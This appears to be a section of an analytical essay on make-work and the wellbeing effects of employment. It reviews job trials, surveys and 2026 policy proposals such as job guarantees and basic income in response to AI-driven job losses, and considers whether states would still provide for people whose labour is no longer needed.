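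Three days a week, workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing by marking a sheet of pictures. This took about two and a half hours a day. They made many mistakes at first but few after the third week.

The wellbeing index combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. At the start, 78% of participants had symptoms of depression, and the job reduced that share by about ten percentage points compared with the control group. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Cash increased life satisfaction about as much as work did, but had little clear effect on the other measures in the index.

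When the eight weeks were over, Hussam and colleagues unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers offered these people 200 taka to answer a short survey instead, and most of them, 55% of all the workers, turned it down. Nearly everyone who accepted the extra week did the work, so they meant their answers. The study's abstract says 66% would give up money to work unpaid, but its detailed results do not support that figure.

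Some may have hoped that working unpaid would lead to a paid job later. To test whether such hopes explained the gains in wellbeing, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate they could show to employers, but it made no difference. Six weeks after the trial, former workers were also no more likely than the cash group to have found a job or to expect one.

### Was the task make-work?

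The researchers invented the counting job to have work to offer in their experiment, so it was make-work by the definition used for the other cases. But they told the workers that, to help refugees, charities needed better information about how refugees spent their time, so the workers had reason to think the job was useful. The trial therefore shows that make-work can improve wellbeing when workers believe it has a purpose. It had no group doing an obviously pointless task, so it can't show how much that belief mattered.

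Several results suggest that the job did not help by filling time. It took seven and a half hours a week, and workers reported spending about as much time idle as people who got cash. The people who had been most idle beforehand did not benefit more than others. But doing the work did matter, because workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last shift.

The clearest change was in how workers saw their place in their families. Participants rated themselves against the person who brought most value to the family. Men rated themselves higher if they had the job and, if anything, lower if they received only cash, while women's ratings improved in both groups. Many of these men had grown up expecting to provide for a household, and paid work let them do that in a way a handout did not.

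None of this shows that jobs make people easier to govern. The trial did not measure protest or political activity, and some of the effects could make resistance more likely. Workers felt more in control of their lives and became more willing to take risks. In Marienthal, despair had kept people out of politics, so people who felt better after getting a job might also have gone back to party meetings. A ruler who cared only about preventing unrest might prefer to leave people unemployed and resigned, provided they had enough to eat.

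### When workers can see that the work is pointless

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested the effect of pointlessness directly in *Man's search for meaning*. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build identical Lego figures, at $2.00 for the first and 11 cents less for each successive one. The students could stop whenever they liked. For half of them, the finished figures collected on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces.

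Students who could see their figures accumulate built 10.6 on average, and those who watched the experimenter take theirs apart built 7.2. The typical student in the second group stopped when the pay fell to $1.40, compared with $1.01 in the first. Seeing their work undone raised the wage students required by about 40%.

In another experiment, 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for pairs of letters on sheets of paper, again for falling pay. When the experimenter looked over each finished sheet and filed it, students completed nine on average. When he put it on a pile without looking, they completed 6.8, almost as few as the 6.3 they completed when he fed each sheet into a shredder.

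Nobody needed the Lego figures or the letter pairs in any of the groups, but in some groups the students could avoid noticing this. This suggests that a government could pay less for make-work if the work looks useful and someone checks it. A clerk may write unread reports for low pay as long as he thinks someone reads them. This may not last, because the students worked for only an hour or two, while a clerk has years to find out that nobody does.

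Ariely and colleagues add that ordering someone to do an obviously pointless task can be a way of showing who is in charge. That might have suited Huayna Capac when he made rebels haul stones, but it would be a poor way to win voters' loyalty. The experiments measured how long students would work, not how they felt, and the students could leave at any time, unlike a family that depends on a public job.

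### How many people think their own jobs are useless

David Graeber, who suspected that pointless jobs suited the powerful, relied heavily on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world and 13% were unsure. Other surveys give much lower figures. The sociologists Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found in 2021 that only about 5% of European Union workers in a 2015 survey rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from about 8% ten years earlier. The economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent found in surveys from 47 countries that 8% of workers considered their job useless to society and another 17% had doubts.

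Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. A shop assistant may know that customers need her and still not think she is contributing to the world. The questions that produced the lower figures are closer to Graeber's definition of a pointless job, and those figures suggest that such jobs are far less common than he believed.

These surveys are a weaker guide to make-work, because whether a job is make-work depends on what the organiser would have bought. The Rohingya workers could honestly have said their job was useful, while a nurse exhausted by paperwork might say hers was not. Hussam and colleagues cite a finding by Soffia and her co-authors that 94% of workers in jobs that sociologists have considered useless or alienating regard their work as meaningful. Some of these workers may understand their jobs better than the sociologists do, while others may need to believe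 their work is meaningful.

### If hardly anyone had a job

Most unemployed people live among neighbours who work, and some of their unhappiness seems to come from the comparison. In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain felt less bad about it when more people around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they officially retired. Their days changed little, but they were no longer failing to do what other people expected of them. If machines did most of the work and nobody expected adults to have jobs, this part of the harm should shrink.

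Marienthal is a reason to doubt that the harm of unemployment would disappear if everyone were out of work. Nearly everyone in the village lost their work at once, and they still became resigned. But they were also very poor, and they had been brought up to be factory workers. A generous basic income would remove the poverty immediately, while the expectation of work might take a generation to fade.

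The refugee camp is closer to a society without work, since hardly anyone there had a job, yet work helped. But the refugees had lost their homes and often their relatives, and had few other ways to spend their time. Jobs were also so scarce that having one may have set a man apart. The trial had only five participants in each block, so it can't show whether he would have gained as much if all his neighbours had been given jobs too.

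Retired people may offer a better comparison for a rich country after automation. Many live contentedly for decades on a pension, with enough money and no shame about not working. But most can look back on a working life, and their friends and habits often date from it. No experiment has followed people who had a secure income from age 20 and never expected to need a job.

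## What governments might do about AI and jobs

Politicians started proposing jobs and payments for people who lose work to AI before many people had lost work to it. Most of the detailed proposals come from the United States, where unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

### Job losses so far

American employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected it to rise by about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Rainey quotes one economist who thinks the country can hardly add jobs because nearly everyone who wants one has one. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes another who thinks that, with almost no net immigration, 47,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment steady.

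Companies blame AI for more of their layoffs than they used to. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Its total from January to November was 692,510, which is 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to a Chinese news item on the same count, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November the share was 28%, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes that insurers and consumer goods makers had joined technology firms in citing AI.

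These counts could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, while a company that quietly stops hiring because of AI announces nothing. Even if the counts are taken at face value, AI would account for less than 1% of the year's layoffs, since American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

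Payroll records are better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses from AI. Even in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, employment had grown by about 4% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, compared with 6% overall.

Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others, a relative fall of about 19%. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them.

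AI is a plausible cause of the gap, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it is the cause. The gap has kept widening, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. If AI is the cause, the people it is keeping out of work are young, like the men Roosevelt put in forestry camps and the graduates Kuwait puts in ministries.

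### When AI could do most work

In Forecasting Research's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, people estimated when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, typically gave an 80% chance that this would happen this century. Assuming it does happen, their median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Respondents also estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Models have improved quickly since the survey, so even the 2028 forecast may be too late.

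Forecasts of when AI could replace human workers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

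At the other extreme, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His company sells AI, so he has inside knowledge of it but also a reason to stress its power. A year and a half later, that rise in unemployment has not happened. Going by these forecasts, a government could have anywhere from a few years to most of a century to prepare.

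### Proposals to provide work

In September 2026 Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of Congress, reintroduced a resolution calling for a federal job guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes an enforceable right to a job for every adult who wants one. The federal government would fund the jobs and local bodies would run them. The work would include caring for children and old people, building transit and protecting the environment. According to her office's *Pressley Federal Jobs Guarantee Bill Summary* (2024), the 2024 version would also have provided health insurance, paid leave and a pension, and barred projects from displacing existing public workers.

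Pressley's argument predates the worry about AI. She presents the guarantee as an unmet demand of the civil rights movement and a way to raise the lowest wages. Her press release calls unemployment "surging", which is hard to reconcile with a national rate that has been below 5% since September 2021.

Greg Casar, another House Democrat, has written a bill specifically about AI. It would tax large AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration, named much like Roosevelt's WPA (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The agency would give grants to states, cities, unions and charities to create jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the budget would grow when more people needed work. The budget for India's job guarantee also grew with need until the 2025 law capped central spending.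 However, Casar's tax depends on AI companies' sales, which a recession could reduce just as it raised unemployment.

Gene Sperling, who was chief economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants full employment to be the goal of AI policy. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that giving everyone equal payments undervalues the purpose and company people get from work, weakens workers' bargaining power and would probably use up money that could create jobs. He points out that Roosevelt chose jobs although his aides told him cheques could cost much less. Sperling also cites a finding that men who served in Roosevelt's forestry camps lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But the camps also provided food, medical care and training, so the finding doesn't show what the work itself did.

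In *After the Wreckage*, the economist Pavlina Tcherneva (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, a job guarantee that is a permanent public option like public schools or the post office. She used to see a job guarantee mainly as a pool of public jobs that would grow in recessions and shrink in booms. Under her new plan, an Uber driver, for example, could instead deliver meals to old people, with regular hours, benefits and a living wage. Private firms would then have to offer better terms to keep their drivers.

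Tcherneva rejects the charge that such programmes produce make-work. She blames their faults on governments that underfunded them and designed them to be temporary. That is partly fair, but it does not explain the stolen wages and missing ponds in India, where the guarantee lasted almost twenty years. Her main argument also assumes that private employers need workers. If AI had already replaced Uber's drivers, a public job would still help them, but it would not force Uber to treat anyone better.

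All four arguments centre on dignity, fairness and pay, not on fear of riots. But politicians asking for votes would be unlikely to mention such a fear, so their public reasons are weak evidence of their motives.

### Proposals to provide money

Sperling describes the proposals he opposes as variations on a basic income. An AI dividend would also pay everyone the same, but the money would come from a public fund, much like Alaska's oil fund, that owned shares in AI companies. Under "universal basic capital", people would receive the shares themselves. The shares could grow in value or collapse, and a household that sold them in a bad year would have nothing left to live on.

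Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country might need some form of basic income, along with lifelong retraining, to soften the loss of whole industries. He said people in government were talking about it, but it was not official policy.

Transition insurance would cost less because it would pay only people who had lost work, and only for a time. The United States used to have a small version for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to imports. If they took a lower-paid job, the government covered half the difference in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Transition insurance helps people move between jobs, so it would do little if few jobs were available.

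Democratic senator Mark Kelly has combined several of these approaches in one bill. It would tax big technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs, according to supporters' statements in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026).

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon, a former Senate budget adviser, oppose both guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income. Gramm's 2022 book with Robert Ekelund and John Early, *The Myth of American Inequality*, attributes a large fall in work among poorer working-age Americans to the growth of government benefits since the 1960s. If that is right, a basic income meant to make up for lost work would itself lead some people to stop working. In the German pilot, €1,200 a month barely changed how many people worked, which is evidence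 against this, though recipients knew the money would stop after three years.

People who oppose both policies can also point out that earlier machines destroyed many occupations, but new occupations appeared and wages rose. That history is a good reason not to build a huge programme in 2026, when unemployment is 4%, but it is a weaker guide to a future in which machines could do the new jobs too.

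### Laws, bills and remarks

China's government has announced plans to protect jobs from AI, but no basic income. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines on spreading AI through the economy. It told officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that could create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a firm could not lawfully dismiss a map-data collector merely because it had switched to AI. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it would produce a policy document on AI and employment.

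China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that supports lazy people, which helps explain the government's preference for jobs over welfare. Fear of unrest may be another reason, since Wen found evidence that state firms hired more minority men after violence in Xinjiang. If a government made it hard to dismiss people, firms would keep workers they no longer needed, which could produce make-work without any public programme. Soviet managers also kept unneeded workers, though for different reasons.

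| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressley's job guarantee | Declare a right to a public job at $25 an hour or more | Resolution in the House, which would create no jobs even if the House adopted it |
| Casar's Work Protection Administration | Tax AI companies to fund public jobs | Bill, not passed |
| Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | Tax technology companies to fund training, paid work and a safety net | Bill, not passed |
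| Sperling's full employment goal | Create jobs in care and other services | Essay |
| Tcherneva's public option | Offer a permanent public job to anyone who wants one | Working paper |
| AI dividends and basic capital | Give everyone equal cash or shares | Various proposals, no American law |
| Stockwood's basic income | Support and retrain people in dying industries | Remark by a minister |
| China's guidelines | Assess risks to jobs and favour AI that creates them | Official policy |

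The American bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, and a policy expert told Xinhua to expect job incentives and more money for education and training. President Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

Some governments already guarantee work or pay everyone, but not because of AI. India's new rural jobs law and Alaska's dividend are the largest examples. In November 2025, the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, started paying every resident about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States largely financed.

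### What people say they want

Lehner (2026), an economist who helped design the job guarantee in Marienthal, has since studied what unemployed people prefer. *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* uses a telephone survey of 1,215 unemployed people in Austria, carried out in five languages between May and July 2021. The interviewers described a guaranteed job doing local non-profit work, open to anyone unemployed for more than a year, and a guaranteed income for everybody. They randomly assigned each person one of three monthly amounts, the same for both schemes. The lowest was about the same as the average unemployment benefit.

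| Monthly amount | Supported guaranteed jobs | Supported guaranteed income | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 84% |

On average, 84% supported guaranteed jobs and 62% supported guaranteed income. Most people supported both. About a quarter favoured the jobs but opposed the income, and hardly anyone held the reverse position.

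The comparison was uneven because the interviewers said the income would replace all existing social benefits, whereas the job would come on top of them. Someone with high rent and a housing allowance might reasonably have rejected the income for that reason alone. Respondents did not have to say what taxes they would pay for either scheme. Only about a quarter of the sample had been out of work for a year or more, so most were judging a job they could not yet have applied for.

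The last column of the table shows how much people's willingness to take the job depended on pay. At €1,000, roughly what the average claimant received in benefits, a third would have taken it. At €1,500, twice as many would have. Lehner also found that people who had been unemployed for longer were less willing to take the job, so fewer people may accept if a government waits several years before offering work.

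Support is lower among people with jobs. In a 2016 survey, 46% of all Austrians favoured a basic income. In 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 45% of American adults favoured a federal payment of $1,000 a month and 54% opposed it. A 2018 poll by Civis Analytics found 52% of Americans for a job guarantee and 29% against, but the pollsters told respondents that a tax on high earners would fund it. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a national basic income, and in October 2025 Hamburg's voters rejected even a trial.

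All these people were deciding in economies where most adults could find work. Sperling notes that Americans are already worried, citing a poll in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But we can't infer from this worry whether people would want public jobs or cheques once the jobs had gone.

### What governments did in 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped much of the world's work in the spring of 2020, rich countries mainly sent money. The United States passed its first relief law on 27 March and began depositing $1,200 per adult into bank accounts about two weeks later. Three rounds of these payments totaled more than $800 billion. The government also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that this supplement left about three-quarters of eligible workers with more than their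 old wages.

Britain's furlough scheme paid employers to keep people on their books. It covered 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, and supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. For the first few months, it barred furloughed workers from doing any work for their employers. In that sense it was the reverse of make-work, because it preserved people's jobs while stopping them from doing the work.

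Creating new jobs was much slower. In July 2020 the British government announced Kickstart, which paid for six-month jobs for young people on benefits. The first participants started work in November, and about 163,000 had started by the time the scheme ended, short of an early aim of 250,000. India moved faster because it already had a jobs programme in every rural district. A government without such a programme would probably have to start with cash payments even if it preferred to offer work.

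Speed also had a price. America's congressional auditors later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits.

The pandemic is an imperfect guide to how governments would respond to automation. Governments wanted people to stay at home, so they could hardly have put them to work building roads. They also expected the old jobs to come back. Job losses from AI may build up over years, which would leave time to plan public work, and many of the jobs would not return.

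The pandemic also doesn't show whether money keeps people quiet. Some of the largest protests in American history followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, while the government was still paying unemployed people an extra $600 a week. The protests were about policing, which the payments could not fix, though they may have been easier to join because fewer people were at work.

### What 10 million jobs would cost

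Suppose that 10 million Americans have no prospect of ordinary work, and the government can give each of them either a job or the same income in cash. At Pressley's minimum of $25 an hour, a job of 2,000 hours a year pays $50,000. If supervision and materials add a quarter, or $12,500, each job costs $62,500 a year. The jobs would then cost $625 billion a year in total, while the cash would cost $500 billion. These figures leave out health insurance and pensions, which the government could provide with either.

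The difference is $125 billion a year, $12,500 per person or $6.25 for each hour worked. For jobs to be the better choice, they must produce at least that much more than the cash does. Call the value of an hour's output *v* and the other benefits of an hour's work *b*, including company, routine, self-respect and anything the neighbours gain from having the person in work. A worker also gives up an hour he could have spent on his children, his garden or his sleep, which has a value *t*. Jobs win if

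*v* + *b* − *t* > $6.25.

In an example with invented values, a woman visits frail old people. Her work is worth $14 an hour, the job's other benefits are worth $4, and the free time she gives up is worth $5. Subtracting her free time leaves $13, so the job is clearly worth paying for. If she instead spends the hour clearing a path that hardly anyone walks on, her work is worth $3 and the total is $2, and the government should have sent her the money.

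Pure make-work has a *v* of zero. It can still be the better choice, but only if working is worth at least $6.25 an hour (a quarter of the wage) more than free time. That is demanding but possible. Most of the workers in the Rohingya camp gave up the equivalent of 44% of their weekly pay to keep working, but their job took only a few hours a week. A 40-hour week would take up much more valuable time.

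The comparison assumes that only people without other prospects would accept either offer. In 2024 half of American employees earned less than $23.80 an hour, so a $25 job could attract tens of millions of people. Paying anyone without a job $50,000 a year would tempt just as many to resign. A basic income avoids that problem by paying everyone, but $50,000 for each of some 270 million adults would cost $13.5 trillion a year, over 40% of GDP. The $625 billion for the jobs, divided equally among those adults, would come to about $2,300 a year each. Unless AI makes the country much richer, a universal payment will be too small to replace a wage.

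### If machines do everything more cheaply

Automation can lower *v*. A gardener's work in a park is worth no more to a city than what the city would otherwise have to pay to get the park clean. If a machine can do an hour of that work for $2, then *v* is at most $2, however much people love the park. The city would still want the park clean for its own sake, but it would choose the gardener over the machine in order to give him a job. By the usual definition, most of his job is make-work, as it was for the men who hauled Vespasian's columns. As machines improve, more public jobs become make-work even if the work itself stays the same.

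Economists usually reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. If every available robot is busy in a hospital, a person must tend the park. But the wage may be too low to live on. If companies can keep building robots that cost $2 an hour to run, nobody will pay a gardener much more than that.

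Humans may keep doing some tasks because people want a person to do them. A good test is whether the person who benefits would still pay for a human if a machine would do the task for free.

People would probably still want human company. A lonely man may want a visitor who has chosen to come and who will remember him, and a machine can't provide that just by talking well. Tastes may change, though, since many people already talk to chatbots for companionship. People would want humans for only some kinds of care. Patients may want a human nurse to give them bad news but prefer a machine to wash them, because it is less embarrassing.

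Civic work has the strongest case for being kept for people. A jury exists so that citizens can judge one another, and even an accurate program couldn't serve that purpose. The same goes for local councils and citizens' assemblies. But such work can't occupy millions of people full-time unless governments create many more trials and assemblies than anyone needs.

Conservation is harder to defend on these grounds. A restored wetland is equally good for birds whether people or robots dug the channels. Volunteers often care about having done the work themselves, but that benefit belongs in *b*, not *v*, and people can enjoy it without a wage. People still play chess without being paid, nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion.

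### When to subsidise work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs ask who should go on working if machines produce more and more income while the value of human labour falls. They argue that society should phase work out gradually, starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least, since they lose least by stopping. Many welfare systems do the opposite, pressing people with the lowest earnings to take any job they can get.

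Korinek and Juelfs accept that work can provide structure and meaning. But they don't think this alone justifies subsidising it, because a person with a secure income who values those things can take a badly paid job or volunteer. They see two better reasons for a subsidy. First, work benefits other people, for example through "social connections or political stability", and the worker doesn't take this into account. Second, people misjudge their own interests. A man might choose to stay at home and only discover after a year that he has become lonely and aimless.

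Tyrants have long been accused of keeping their subjects busy to prevent revolt. A democratic government could openly pay for work for the sake of political stability, since everyone gains if working people are less likely to riot. But this is a reason to fund work only if it keeps the peace better than the same income would, and there is little direct evidence that it does. In Liberia, the men who most clearly stayed out of trouble were those still expecting money, not those with more work.

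Korinek and Juelfs also think that in the long run it would be better to find other ways to provide the benefits of work. On the figures for 10 million people, a government could send the cash and still have $125 billion to spend on workshops, sports clubs, choirs and volunteer projects. People who wanted structure could join them, and nobody would lose an income by leaving. This would not help people who misjudge their interests and never turn up, and clubs may not give people the standing that a paid job does.

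### Would the state provide either?

These plans all assume that governments will want to look after people whose labour they don't need. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine question this in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some states with a lot of oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that depends on taxing wages has a selfish reason to build schools and hospitals, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax, but a government funded by oil lacks that incentive. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect in many more countries, and on companies as well as governments.

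Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, markets and culture have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who could strike, desert or work slowly. If AI takes over those roles, people lose that leverage, even if no AI system rebels and no politician plans to harm anyone. Losses of leverage in the economy and in politics could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI could lobby for laws that make human workers even less necessary.

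The evidence from oil states is mixed. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head after finding oil in the 1990s, but its ruling family took much of the money and most people stayed poor. Kuwait's rulers do not need their citizens' labour either, but they share the oil money through government jobs. Norway, which Drago and Laine discuss as an exception, had a strong democracy before it found oil and has saved most of the revenue for the public. Dependence on oil therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people, and the institutions that existed before the money arrived seem to matter a great deal.

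Elections are the most obvious protection. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet pensions and health care for the old take up about a third of American federal spending. Politicians who try to cut them usually fail, as George W. Bush did in 2005 with a plan to divert part of Social Security into private accounts. But pensioners can say they paid in during their working lives, and younger voters expect to be old one day. Adults who had never worked could still vote, but they couldn't say they had paid in. By Kulveit and co-authors' argument, their votes would also count for less because they could not back them up by striking or refusing to pay taxes.

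People also defend benefits they are used to, as the Saudi king found when he tried to cut allowances, but getting used to a benefit takes time. In 2021 the United States paid most parents up to $300 a month for each child, and Congress let the payments lapse after six months. The child poverty rate, counting government benefits, rose from 5.2% to 12.4% the next year, without significant unrest. This suggests that people would be safer if a dividend began while they still had jobs, savings and influence, rather than in an emergency.

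A government that did not need its people's labour could still need their acquiescence, so their remaining protection is its fear of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and spent much of the country's new oil revenue on roads, schools and clinics there as well as on the army.

AI may weaken this protection too. Revolutions have often succeeded when soldiers refused to shoot, as in Petrograd in 1917, but armed machines would shoot when ordered. Surveillance already seems to help governments limit protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect in places that had bought more of it. China was already good at repression, and cameras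 alone might achieve less in a country with weaker police.

Cheap surveillance would also remove one of the reasons for inventing work, which is to keep track of people. A foreman who called the roll each morning knew where his men were. A government with cameras and phone records can know the same about people who have no job, without paying them $25 an hour to show up for one.
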